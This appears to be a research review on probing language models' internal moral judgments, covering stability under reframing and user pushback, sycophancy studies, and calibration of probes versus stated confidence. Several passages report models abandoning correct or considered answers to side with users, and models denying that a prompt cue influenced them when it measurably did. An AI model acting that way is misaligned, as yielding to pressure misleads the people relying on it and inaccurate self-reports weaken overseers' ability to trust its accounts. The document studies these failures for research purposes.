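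The study concerns motives, though, rather than verdicts. Someone can believe that Dr Bauer acted out of spite and still think he was right to report the fraud. A model could likewise report motives accurately while suppressing a judgment that an act was wrong. Testing for this would require anchor examples of clearly right and clearly wrong acts, a probe trained to tell them apart, and a readout taken at the token just before the model answers Yes or No.

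## Stability under reframing and user pressure

Anchors also let us compare how far a readout and an answer move when someone rewords a story or pushes the model to change its mind. Suppose a researcher rewrites a story more sympathetically. The probe's score, before its conversion to a probability, falls by 0.4, and the gap between the model's Yes and No logits falls by 6. The answer seems to have moved fifteen times as far. Dividing each change by the distance between the anchors gives a fairer comparison:

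relative shift = change in score / (average for clearly wrong acts − average for clearly acceptable acts)

Suppose the probe's readout shifts by 0.4 and the model's answer shifts by 6. If clear cases are 4 apart on the probe's scale and 12 apart on the answer's scale, the readout has shifted by 10% of that distance and the answer by 50%. The readout is steadier in this example, but by a factor of five rather than the factor of 15 between the raw shifts.

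Counting changed verdicts is less informative, because whether a verdict changes also depends on where the case started. The householder's answer was at 0.40, and the model in that example switches from No to Yes at 0.56, where the two logits are equal. A shift of 0.20 towards "wrong" would move his answer to 0.60 and reverse the verdict, but the same shift would move an act that started at 0.10 only to 0.30, leaving its verdict unchanged.

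*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) gave models from five families a choice between two options and added short cues, such as the user's preference for saving one group of people. The cues changed how often the models chose an option by 12 to 18 percentage points on average, depending on the benchmark. Rerunning the prompts without a cue changed it by 1 to 3 points, so some movement is noise.

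On choices about whom to save from death, 18% of the statistically significant effects were backfires, meaning that the model shifted away from the option the cue favored. Shifts in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, so a study should also report the average size of the shifts regardless of direction. Asking the model whether a cue affected it is a poor substitute for measuring the effect. In 78% of the significant backfires that Blandfort and colleagues followed up, the model identified the cue but denied that it had made any difference.

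### One event in three framings

*Decoded but Unused* measures how reframing moves a model's answers before and after post-training. Konrad and colleagues took 50 moral dilemmas from *Attack on Titan* and 50 from *Game of Thrones*, and wrote three versions of each, one sympathetic to the actor, one condemning and one abstract. They then asked the pretrained-only and post-trained Gemma-3-4B models whether the actions were justified. A higher Yes-minus-No score means a judgment more favourable to the actor.

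| | Pretrained | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic score minus condemning score, in logits (95% interval) | +0.04 (−0.09 to 0.16) | +12.18 (9.48 to 14.82) |
| Dilemmas where the sympathetic version scored higher | 51% | 83% |
| Best accuracy of a probe for the framing | 92.0% | 96.5% |
| Alignment of the framing direction with the answer direction, layer 25 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

In the post-trained model, the average score was about −12 for the condemning versions, −8 for the abstract ones and 0 for the sympathetic ones. Replacing the output of ten attention heads with its average reduced the shift in score from 12.18 to 5.04, while doing the same to ten random heads had almost no effect. Nine other post-trained models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, also gave higher scores to the sympathetic versions, by 3.60 to 17.75 logits.

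So both versions of Gemma represent the framing, but it measurably affects the answers of only the post-trained one. The study doesn't show that the pretrained model has a steady moral judgment and that post-training taught it to be swayed.

The probe detects the framing, so a perfect one gives opposite scores to two oppositely framed descriptions of the same event. Konrad and colleagues didn't train a probe on verdicts, so we don't know whether a readout of wrongness would have stayed the same when the answers changed.

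The pretrained model's shift of 0.04 logits is also hard to interpret because the study reports no anchors, such as the model's scores for clearly justified and clearly unjustified acts. If those scores differed by only 0.1 logits, the shift would be 40% of the span. Similarly, the post-trained model's shift of 12.18 logits would be about 30% of a span of 40 and about 80% of a span of 15. The interval in the table implies that the pretrained model's shift typically varied by only about 0.6 logits between dilemmas, compared with about 14 in the post-trained model. The pretrained model's judgment may be steady, or its output may barely depend on the question.

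Another problem is that the framings differ in more than tone. In one *Game of Thrones* scene, a servant, Hodor, dies holding a door shut so that others can escape. The sympathetic version describes a loyal man who did not hesitate. The condemning version describes a man who didn't understand what was happening and could not have refused, and it blames the people who left him there. A reader could reasonably judge the two versions differently, since consent matters and they seem to invite judgments of different people.

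This explanation is more plausible because the shift was still +10.78 in a control using ten dilemmas whose versions matched in length, register and emotional vocabulary. If emotional wording isn't responsible, the cause may be which facts each version mentions and whose point of view it takes. Ten dilemmas is a small sample, but I would not treat the whole 12.18 shift as a failure of stability.

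The post-trained model also scored the sympathetic version lower than the condemning one in 17 dilemmas. In 15 of these, the sympathetic version was a wrongdoer's own account, such as an executioner's reflections or a group's defence of mass killing. A person might also judge a wrongdoer more harshly after reading a self-serving confession. Without these 15 dilemmas, the average shift was +15.22.

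### Readouts from early layers

If framing affects the answer only late in the model, an earlier layer might contain a judgment that framing hasn't swayed. Konrad and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the hidden state after every layer, to get a Yes-minus-No score at each depth. The scores for the three framings were indistinguishable for roughly the first 20 of the 34 layers.

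They also tested how the hidden states at layer 20 contributed to the final answer. They replaced the last token's hidden state at that layer with the one from the condemning version of a dilemma while the model processed the sympathetic version. On average, this moved the final score 89% of the way to the condemning version's score. The reverse replacement moved it 52% of the way to the sympathetic version's score. So the hidden state already contained much of the difference that later shifted the verdict. The logit lens did not show it because the model had not yet converted it into a preference for Yes or No.

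A readout from an early layer can be steady simply because the judgment hasn't formed yet. Clearly wrong and clearly acceptable acts can serve as anchors to check for this, since a layer that contains a judgment should separate them. If the anchors are only 0.04 apart at a given layer, even a shift of 0.02 is half the distance between them.

### What probes found about factual sycophancy

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with the user at the expense of the truth, is easiest to study on factual questions, because it's clear when a model has abandoned a correct answer. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) asked two small models questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and then expressed mild doubt about the answers ("I don't think that's right, are you sure?"). Gemma-3-4B changed from a correct answer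 to an incorrect one on 21% of the questions, and from incorrect to correct on 11%.

A probe for changes from correct to incorrect answers reached 99.6% accuracy at layer 15. Steering attention heads against the directions that such probes found raised Gemma's accuracy after the challenge from 42.6% to 53.6%, so these directions affect the model's behaviour. But they overlapped little with those that earlier research had linked to truthfulness. The probes detect that the model is giving in, but they can't show whether it still represents its first answer as true.

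Classifiers may also respond to the wording a model uses when it gives in to a user. One example of a sycophantic reply begins with "You are absolutely correct to question me!", which a classifier could recognise without detecting anything about the model's beliefs.

Probes trained to detect sycophancy about facts don't always detect it about opinions. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compares conversations in which a model accepts a false claim with conversations in which it drops a neutral stance and adopts the user's opinion. In Gemma-3-12B, a probe trained on the factual conversations had an AUC of 0.98 on new factual conversations and 0.91 on opinion conversations. In Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.61. Moral verdicts seem closer to opinions than to facts, so in some models a probe trained on factual sycophancy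 might miss cases where the model changes its moral verdict to agree with the user.

Probes trained on correctness come closer to testing whether a model's internal answer stays the same under pressure. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a probe to predict whether Qwen2.5-7B's first answer to a factual question was correct, then applied the same probe while the user asked again, agreed, or suggested a different answer. If the probe tracked truth, its score should have risen only when the model switched to the correct answer, but it also rose on 79 of the 80 questions that the model kept getting wrong.

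Tran concludes that the score is associated with the model keeping its answer, whether or not the answer is true. The pattern held on new questions in Qwen2.5-7B and had some support in Llama-3-8B, but it failed on new questions in the other four models. A probe that passes its tests on first answers can therefore measure something else after the user replies.

The timing of the readout also matters. In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko (2026) looked for the sentences in a model's written reasoning that commit it to a user's wrong answer (these "anchors" are unrelated to the clear-cut cases that set the scale). In one conversation, the user said her grandmother had lost her village to a tsunami, and wrongly suggested tidal waves as the answer to a geology question. The model reasoned towards the correct answer at first, but when it mentioned the user's loss, the log ratio of the correct answer's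 probability to the suggested answer's fell from +5.4 to −2.4.

In the four reasoning models that Duszenko tested, agreement with the user built up gradually during the reasoning rather than being fixed by the prompt. A readout taken at the end of the prompt could therefore look steady even when the model ends up agreeing with the user, because the shift happens later.

### Moral verdicts under pushback

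Research on moral verdicts under pushback mostly measures models' answers rather than their hidden states. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested 11 closed models on 240 short stories from the commonsense part of ETHICS. After the model gave a verdict, the user asked for it again, either with one line of pushback or, in a matched control, without it. Subtracting the control's rate of changed verdicts isolates the effect of the pushback.

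Some lines stated the opposite verdict as the user's opinion, and others disputed the answer without offering another. The two kinds of pushback affected different models:

| Model | Fairly confident opposing opinion | Hedged dispute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +38.1 points | +4.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 points | +4.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 points | +21.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 points | +15.2 points |

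Across ten models, the rankings under opinions and under disputes were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.01. A readout might therefore be steadier than a model's verdicts under one kind of pushback but not under another. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) similarly reports that flattery and group agreement shifted models' hidden states along different directions.

The effect of an opposing opinion also depends heavily on how settled the model's verdict was beforehand. Huang and Zhang measured this by first sampling 21 verdicts per story. When Claude Sonnet 5 had given the same verdict all 21 times, the opposing opinion raised its rate of changed verdicts by 17.5 points. On the ten stories where its verdicts were most divided, the increase was 91.7 points. We would expect this pattern if the opinion shifted the model's judgment by similar amounts across stories, enough to change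 the verdict in borderline cases but not in clear ones, although the study doesn't measure these shifts directly.

Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, measured movements too small to change a verdict. They gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas with answers from 1 to 7 and, for seven of the models, recorded the probability of each digit. They then reminded each model of its answer and presented an argument for another position. The average answer moved 30 to 50% of the distance towards that position when it was one or two steps away, and 7 to 24% when it was four or more steps away.

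Models also gave more weight to a position when the prompt presented it as their own earlier answer, even though the researchers had invented that answer. In simulated group discussions, the more capable models tended to resist a majority if at least one participant supported them, but yielded when everyone disagreed with them.

These percentages are fractions of the distance to the proposed position, whereas relative shifts, as defined above, are fractions of the distance between clear cases. They show that a bare verdict is too coarse a measure, because a model can move a third of the way towards the user and still give the same answer.

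### Moral readouts during a reversal

No published study seems to track a moral readout while a user talks a model out of its verdict. The nearest result comes from Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They trained a linear probe in Gemma 3 27B on yes-or-no questions about ethics, then told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should give the opposite of its real answers. After a few examples, the probe's scores reversed, so unethical answers scored as more ethical than ethical ones.

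When the model was told to say the opposite in a game, the probe's readout of its moral judgment changed along with its answers. But the instruction gave the model no reason to revise any moral view. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the probe had learned to detect which answer the model was expected to give. Before the game, this was nearly always the ethical answer, so ordinary test questions couldn't reveal the mistake.

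Including opposite-day examples in the probe's training data fixed this problem for factual questions, but the improved probe still reversed in other conversations. After dialogue in which the model claimed to be conscious or described the spiritual power of chakras, the probe's scores for questions on that topic flipped, while its scores for general science questions stayed roughly the same. The reversals appeared in every layer where factuality was reliably decodable, starting about a third of the way through the model, so no earlier layer contained a formed answer that the conversation had not swayed.

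In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the probe's scores swung back and forth with each change of speaker. Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-play, with the probe tracking what is true according to the character the model is currently playing. The scores changed much less after science-fiction stories that were clearly fiction.

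A moral version of this experiment would need a probe trained on clear cases of right and wrong, including opposite-day examples. The researcher would read the probe just before the model gives its verdict, both before and after the pushback, and compare the relative shifts in the readout and the answer. If the answer shifted a lot and the readout only a little, that would be the first direct evidence of a moral judgment that survives capitulation. But Tran's result suggests that the user's reply might change what the readout means, so the researcher would also need to put the clear cases through the same pushback.

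### Typos, unusual word order and translation

Readouts can also fail without user pressure. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) took true and false statements and added typos or stray punctuation, translated them into French and Spanish, or reordered them to sound like Yoda ("Much to learn, you still have"). They tested probes on ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. On the easiest dataset, probes of Llama-3.1-8B separated true from false statements with an AUC of at least 0.96 in the original wording. The AUC fell as the changes made the text less probable under the model.

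Haller and colleagues trained a new probe for each kind of altered text, so the decline occurred because the hidden states separated true from false less clearly, not because the wording was unfamiliar to the probe. The decline was about as steep when they kept only questions the model had answered correctly in a standard test. A probe trained only on clean text would probably do worse on messages full of typos.

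Haller and colleagues also tested the model's own answers on that dataset, using the probability it assigned to "true" when asked about each statement. The AUC for these answers declined more steeply than that of a linear probe, with a slope of −0.64 against −0.43. With a non-linear probe, the 70-billion-parameter Llama had the steepest decline of all the models, but Llama's answers became slightly more robust as the model got larger.

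These are factual statements, but moral readouts have shown a similar weakness. The scores from Xu and colleagues' ethics probes correlated only weakly between original and reworded scenarios. People asking for moral advice often write hurriedly and make mistakes, so a probe that works only on tidy benchmark text would be of little use to them.

### When a verdict should change

The relative shift is undefined for a probe that gives every story the same score, because the distance between its clear cases is zero. A more realistic problem is a probe that has learned to react to words such as "stole". It could separate clear cases of theft from harmless acts, and its score would stay the same when only the tone changed. But the score would also stay the same if the story added that the owner had given permission.

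Whether a change is an error depends on what caused it. Suppose the householder has received a verdict of "not wrong" and someone then replies in one of these ways:

| Reply | Should the verdict change? |
|---|---|
| "Please just tell me he was rude." | No, this only expresses a wish |
| "Are you sure?" | No, though it is a reason to check the reasoning |
| "The salesman had just said he felt faint and needed help." | Yes, this is a relevant fact |
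| "He could have let the man finish one sentence at almost no cost." | Perhaps, depending on how good the argument is |
| "Everyone I asked thought it was rude." | It depends on what the verdict is supposed to report |

The last reply raises a problem for this whole field. A report of what people think is good evidence if "wrong" means what most people would condemn, but much weaker evidence if the model is supposed to judge for itself. A probe trained on Reddit votes has the same ambiguity in its labels.

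Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, propose judging a change of answer by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer turns out to be correct. A model with no reason to doubt the detail about the salesman feeling faint would be warranted in changing its verdict, even if the user had invented that detail. A model that changes its answer just because the user says "you're wrong" has made a mistake, even if its first answer happened to be wrong. The labels in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) depend on whether the answer is correct, so a model that repeats a user's correct sum counts as genuinely agreeing. This approach works for arithmetic but is hard to apply to a moral dilemma with no agreed answer.

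Models that resist users' suggestions also tend to ignore evidence. Shapira and colleagues gave models factual questions with a suggestion that contradicted their initial answer. The suggestion was correct in half of the cases. When it came from the user, Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. Opus would look far better on a sycophancy test, but it also adopted only 27% of suggestions from sources described as reliable, such as a textbook or an expert, compared with 98% for Sonnet. System prompts that warned models against deferring to the user also made them less responsive to reliable sources.

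Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tried to measure whether models yield more to pressure towards the right answer than away from it on moral questions. They told nine models that experts or a majority favoured one answer, without giving reasons. On factual questions, the models followed 40% of nudges towards the correct answer and 32% of nudges away from it. On moral questions from the ETHICS benchmark, they followed 36.8% of nudges towards the benchmark's answer and 37.1% of nudges away from it. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can't tell good moral pressure from bad.

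That conclusion is doubtful, because the models' moral answers matched the labels only 50.3% of the time before any nudge, which is chance level. If a model's answers are unrelated to the labels, we should expect equal rates for nudges towards and away from the label. Even GPT-4o scored 48.6%, while the models in ProMoral-Bench scored 88 to 95% on ETHICS with a plain question, so the question format or the labels may be at fault.

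A better test would pair each push that adds no relevant information with a relevant fact of similar length, and measure how far each shifts the readout and the stated answer. Suppose a plea from the user shifts the readout by 10% and the answer by 50%, while the news that the salesman felt faint shifts the readout by 12% and the answer by 90%. The readout is much steadier under the plea, but it shifts only slightly more in response to a fact that ought to settle the case. The answer changes too much under the plea but still responds far more strongly to the fact. The stated answer could well be the better signal for someone who wants moral advice about a situation as it unfolds, even though it is less stable.

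## Confidence on contested moral cases

If 60 of 100 people call an act wrong and the rest disagree, any yes-or-no verdict contradicts at least 40 of them, but a number can reflect the split. The signals to compare on contested cases are therefore the probe's score, the token-level probability of "wrong", and the model's stated confidence.

### Two measures of calibration

Calibration is the match between a predictor's scores and how often the event happens. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes it from accuracy. A model that always reports a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are right.

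*Expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts the scores into bins, often ten of equal width, and averages the gap between score and outcome:

ECE = sum over bins of (cases in bin / all cases) × |share labelled "wrong" in bin − average score in bin|

Suppose a probe's scores average 0.8 on 60 stories, 70% of which are labeled "wrong", and 0.3 on another 40 stories, 25% of which are labeled "wrong". The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

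The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between score and label, where the label is 1 for "wrong" and 0 for "acceptable":

Brier = average of (score − label)²

Lower is better for both ECE and the Brier score, but a predictor can have a low ECE without distinguishing between stories. Suppose 90% of raters condemn the act in half of the stories and 30% condemn it in the other half, so 60% of all judgments are "wrong". A predictor that gives every story 0.6 has an ECE of 0 against these judgments, and so does one that gives 0.9 to the first half and 0.3 to the second. Their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.15, respectively. ECE also changes with the choice of bins, so it is best to report both metrics.

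### What a moral probability of 0.6 could mean

A score of 0.6 for "wrong" might mean a 60% chance that the act is wrong. Someone persuaded by arguments against eating meat could be 90% sure that eating meat is wrong while knowing that most people disagree. To check whether such a number is calibrated, we would need a record of which acts really are wrong, but moral datasets only record what people said about them.

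It might instead be the share of people who call the act wrong. A survey can measure that share, although the result depends on who is asked.

The score might instead measure how wrong the act is. Nearly everyone might agree that taking a pen home from the office is wrong, but only slightly, so the share who condemn it could be 0.95 and the severity 0.1. Perhaps half of people would condemn assisted dying, many of them as a very serious wrong. Severity isn't a probability, so calibration doesn't apply to it. A researcher would have to compare the scores with people's ratings of severity.

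A probe's training labels largely determine what it estimates. If each story has one label for the majority view, logistic regression estimates the chance that most raters would condemn the act. If the training data contain every rater's vote, it estimates the share of raters who would condemn it. The token-level probability of "wrong" is how often the model would give that answer under ordinary random sampling. A model asked "How sure are you?" could be reporting confidence in its own verdict or in other people's agreement, so a researcher who wants the share should ask what percentage of people would condemn the act.

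A score near the middle can also have several causes. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish uncertainty caused by an ambiguous input from uncertainty caused by a lack of knowledge. A story may leave out a fact that would settle the matter, or readers may know all the facts and still disagree. A probe can give 0.5 because the story is unlike anything in its training data. Adding the missing fact should move the score if the story was incomplete, but it won't settle a disagreement about principles.

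### When 60% of raters say "wrong"

Suppose a test set has 100 cases, and 60% of raters call each one "wrong". One predictor gives every case a 0.95 probability of being "wrong", and another gives every case 0.60. All 100 labels are "wrong" if we score the predictors against the majority label, but only 60% are if we score them against individual raters.

| Score given to every case | ECE, majority label | ECE, individual raters | Brier, majority label | Brier, individual raters |
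|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.0025 | 0.3625 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.24 |

A prediction of 0.95 is much better than 0.60 when the target is the majority label. The ranking reverses when the target is individual raters' judgments, because 0.60 is then perfectly calibrated and 0.95 is far too high.

Both predictors classify all 100 acts as wrong, so both have 100% accuracy against the majority label, and accuracy can't distinguish them. Against individual raters, one predictor has a Brier score of 0.24, the best any single score per case can achieve here, because it comes entirely from the raters' disagreement. The other predictor scores 0.3625, which is that 0.24 plus the square of the 0.35 gap between its score and the share of raters who judged the act wrong.

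A probe trained on majority labels learns to be confident about cases like these, because they are all labeled "wrong". If its calibration is also measured against majority labels, finding that it is better calibrated than the model's answers doesn't show whether it detects disagreement. Testing that requires data that include the individual votes.

### Probes for the opinions of groups

Research on opinion surveys already uses the share of people giving each answer as the target. *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?* (Jahanparast, Hong and Chang, ICLR 2026) tested whether hidden states contain more information about public opinion than a model's outputs do. The target was the distribution of answers in each of 22 demographic groups, for example 45% "agree", 35% "disagree" and 20% "unsure" (invented numbers).

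Jahanparast and colleagues found that their probes matched the human distributions 52 to 66% better than the outputs did. The information appeared rapidly in the middle layers, and they attribute the gap to the final unembedding, the matrix that produces the logits. On this account, the information is still present just before the final step, but that step reads it out badly.

They also used a sparse autoencoder to find features in the attention heads that respond to particular groups. Changing these features moved the model's outputs closer to or further from a group's answers.

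Jahanparast and colleagues describe the gain as competitive with fine-tuning, using nearly 300 times less computation. As with moral probes, much of the lead over the original outputs may therefore come from training on human answers, but the probe still predicts opinions with little computation.

Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, examined a similar gain more closely, using the pretrained model Mistral-7B and Pew Research Center survey data for groups defined by two attributes, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29. The probes' predictions were 22 to 30% closer to the survey results than the model's own answers.

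The probes had learned very little about differences between groups, though. Robbani compared them with a baseline that ignores which group is in question and predicts the average answer of the other groups to the same question. These are the distances from the survey results for two of the six kinds of group, where lower is better:

| Groups defined by | Probe | Average of the other groups |
|---|---|---|
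| Age and party | 0.211 | 0.133 |
| Education and income | 0.234 | 0.135 |

The baseline beat every probe by a wide margin. Robbani also ranked the groups by their predicted opinion on each question and correlated that ranking with the true one. The correlations were 0.02 to 0.07 for a probe on all of layer 11 and 0.06 to 0.11 for the model's own answers. Sampling noise in the surveys would have allowed correlations above 0.8. The probes mainly predicted how people in general answer a question. They could have learned this from the other groups' answers, since Robbani tested them by leaving out one group at a time.

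Researchers should compare a moral probe with the same kind of baseline. If the probe predicts that 60% of readers will condemn a story about a cancelled wedding invitation, they should check whether that prediction is more accurate than the average share of readers who condemn other wedding stories.

### Asking the model for percentages

Both comparisons would be fairer if the model could state the distribution itself. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked three open models with 32 to 72 billion parameters how people in 66 countries and regions would answer questions from the World Values Survey. They obtained one distribution from the probabilities of the answer letters and another by asking the model to write a percentage for each option.

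The written percentages were closer to the survey results, scoring 0.843 to 0.875 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, while the token probabilities scored 0.765 to 0.804. The token probabilities were too concentrated on one or two options, and the written percentages were slightly too spread out. Both methods were about equally good at picking a country's most common answer, so the advantage of the written percentages came from better matching how answers were spread across the options.

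Liu and colleagues didn't test probes, so we can't tell how a probe would compare with written percentages. But token probabilities are a weak baseline for a probe that predicts how opinion divides, and a large gain over them may partly reflect that they are too concentrated.

The percentages also have a weakness, because for 37% of the questions, the option with the highest written percentage differed from the one the model would choose when answering as a member of the group. A model could correctly report that 60% of people condemn an act and then answer that the act is acceptable. These answers conflict only if the model is supposed to be answering for those people rather than giving its own verdict.

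Spread-out predictions can also score well simply because people's answers are spread out. When one model was given no instruction to represent a country, its percentages matched Mongolia's survey answers more closely than those of all but one other country or region. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the Mongolian answers being spread almost evenly across the options. If a moral test set contained only cases that split people roughly in half, a predictor that always gave 0.5 would likewise score very well.

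### Forecasting votes from activations

Probes trained on survey data are fitted to the kind of data they must predict. Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Tokens*, avoided this by training probes on political parties' policy positions, then using those probes to estimate how different kinds of people vote. They tested seven models on national elections in six countries.

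Their method relies on the feed-forward step in each layer, which adds a weighted sum of fixed vectors to the hidden state. The vectors are the same for every input, but the weights depend on the text. Ball and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They trained a probe for each party to recognise statements of its positions, using material from voting-advice websites.
2. They selected the fixed vectors that aligned unusually closely with the probe's direction, and kept those that affected the probability of the party's name.
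3. They gave the model descriptions of invented voters, with details such as age, education and views on immigration, and recorded the weights on these vectors.
4. They averaged the weights over many voters to estimate each party's support, and compared the results with election surveys.

These estimates were often closer to the survey results than estimates from token probabilities were. The gains were most consistent for demographic attributes such as age and education in the United States and the United Kingdom. For political orientation, they were strong in the United Kingdom and much weaker in the Netherlands. In most countries, the method outperformed token probabilities more often in post-trained models than in pretrained ones.

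Ball and colleagues also gave the models the same party positions in the prompt, and the models' answers were often still worse than the activation-based estimates. This comparison is better evidence that the hidden states contain extra information than a comparison with a plain prompt would be.

For contested moral cases, their most relevant finding is that the gains from using activations instead of token probabilities were larger where the model's output probabilities were spread out. They suggest using activations only in such cases. But the regression behind this advice included only cases in which activations had already done better, so researchers can use it to judge where the gains may be larger, but not to predict whether activations will do better at all.

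Ball and colleagues say explicitly that their results don't mean models hold preferences. The activations reflect associations between kinds of voters and parties.

### Probes and stated confidence on factual questions

The clearest calibration results come from questions that have correct answers. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast news events. The model wrote out its reasoning, gave an answer and stated the probability that the answer was right. A probe on the hidden states from the reasoning predicted whether the forecast would be correct.

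On 3,020 forecasts, the probe's expected calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. The model was overconfident at the top of the scale. It was right 70% of the time when its stated confidence was about 0.93, and only 44% of the time when it was about 0.75.

The two signals ranked the forecasts almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.756 and 0.758, so the probe's advantage was in calibration. One of the three probe designs lacked this advantage because it was persistently overconfident.

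The difference in calibration was larger in two general-purpose models. In GLM-4.7-Flash, ECE was 0.054 for the probe and 0.287 for stated confidence. In GLM-4.5-Air, it was 0.102 for the probe and 0.255 for stated confidence.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, offer an explanation for such gaps. They had models answer each question 50 times and trained a probe to predict the share of correct answers. In the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's score correlated with this share at 0.80. The probe's direction was almost at right angles to that of a second probe, which predicted the confidence the model would state (cosine similarity below 0.04). Miao and Ungar conclude that the model represents how likely it is to be right but doesn't use this when stating its confidence.

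The right angle between the two directions is weaker evidence of unrelated signals than it seems. If a hidden state contains two numbers that are always equal, a probe that reads only the first and a probe that reads only the second will give identical scores, even though their directions are at right angles. To find out whether two signals are related, a researcher should compare their scores on the same questions as well as their directions.

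Miao and Ungar's steering results are more persuasive. Adding a multiple of a confidence direction to the hidden states raised or lowered the model's stated confidence fairly smoothly, and adjusting the stated confidence to match the accuracy probe reduced calibration error by a factor of four to seven.

However, stated confidence does help predict how models behave. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models factual questions with an option not to answer. Both token probabilities and stated confidence helped predict when a model would decline, although stated confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Steering one of the models towards higher confidence made it decline less often. Kumaran and colleagues conclude from that model's hidden states just before the answer that both signals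 capture only part of a richer internal representation of confidence.

### Token probabilities depend on the prompt

Token probabilities depend on the text before the answer, though they might seem more objective than stated confidence. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers that five models had given to factual questions and measured each answer's probability in different contexts. One was the bare question, and another was the prompt that had originally asked the model for its best guess and a probability.

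| Average over 20 combinations of model and dataset | AUC |
|---|---|
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the original prompt | 0.757 |
| Stated confidence | 0.702 |

Of the two signals, stated confidence appears to rank answers better with the bare question but worse with the original prompt. Changing the context shifted the difference in ECE between the signals by 0.287 on average, almost as much as the full difference after the bare question (0.304). Most of the shift came from the instruction in the prompt rather than the position of the answer.

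The probability a model assigns to a moral verdict could also easily change with the prompt. For example, the probability of "wrong" may be 0.6 after "Was this wrong?" but 0.8 after a prompt that asks for a verdict and a confidence score. The probability should be measured with the same prompt that produced the verdict, and the comparison is worth repeating with at least one other prompt.

### Recalibration and new cases

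Since the forecasting probe and the stated confidence ranked forecasts equally well, a simple correction might remove much of the difference between them. If a model is right 70% of the time when it states 0.93 and 44% of the time when it states 0.75, one can replace those values with 0.70 and 0.44. *Isotonic regression* fits such a correction across the whole scale and never gives a higher stated confidence a lower corrected value. *Temperature scaling* is even simpler and divides the logits by one constant. Both need cases with known outcomes, but far fewer than a probe usually needs.

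In the example with 60% of raters, recalibration would close the whole gap. If a model outputs 0.95 for every case, changing that number to 0.60 is enough to make it perfectly calibrated against individual raters.

Recalibration can correct confidence scores that are on the wrong scale but can't add information they lack, and its results in experiments are mixed. Sarfati and colleagues tested probes on 580 answers to competition mathematics problems, using two versions of Qwen3-8B. In the version trained for better calibration, recalibrated stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.125, slightly better than the probe's 0.143, although the probe ranked the answers better. In the original version, the probe's ECE was 0.083, while the best alternative, recalibrated token probabilities, had an ECE of 0.270. In Robbani's survey experiment, fitting a temperature reduced the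 error of the model's answers only from 0.300 to 0.298 for groups defined by age and party.

A probe has a head start here because fitting it to labels also calibrates it. Logistic regression chooses the constant b so that, across the training cases,

sum of (score − label) = 0

The probe's average score therefore equals the share of training cases labelled "wrong". A model's stated confidence isn't tied to the labels in any comparable way, so this is another advantage the probe gets from its training data.

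This guarantee covers only the training cases. Suppose half of the acts in the training data are wrong, but only 20% of those in a new set are. If the probe's scores still average 0.5 on the new set, its ECE there must be at least 0.3, however well it ranks the acts. People who ask a chatbot about their own conflicts may similarly differ from the narrators in a benchmark in how often their acts are wrong.

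Sarfati and colleagues' forecasting probe became less accurate about its own reliability on questions from new sources:

| Source of questions | Probe ECE | Stated confidence ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as training | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| Sky Sports | 0.064 | 0.089 |
| Al Jazeera | 0.140 | 0.178 |

The probe still outperformed the stated confidence on Al Jazeera questions, but its error there was higher than the stated confidence's error on the original dataset. Xu and colleagues' moral probes had much larger errors when they were trained on one part of ETHICS and tested on another, although the questions changed as well as the cases. A researcher should therefore fit both the probe and the recalibration on one collection of stories and test them on another.

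### Probes that detect a dilemma

A probe can also respond strongly to a contested case without containing any verdict on it. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, studied this kind of probe in OLMo-2 1B. He began with six probes, one for each moral concern in psychology's moral foundations theory (care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity). He then trained 15 more, one for each pair of concerns that can conflict.

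In one text about a conflict between care and authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. The probe for this conflict learned to distinguish 20 such texts from neutral sentences of similar length. The 15 probes averaged 94.2% accuracy, but each probe's figure is its highest accuracy across 16 layers, measured on only four held-out pairs of texts.

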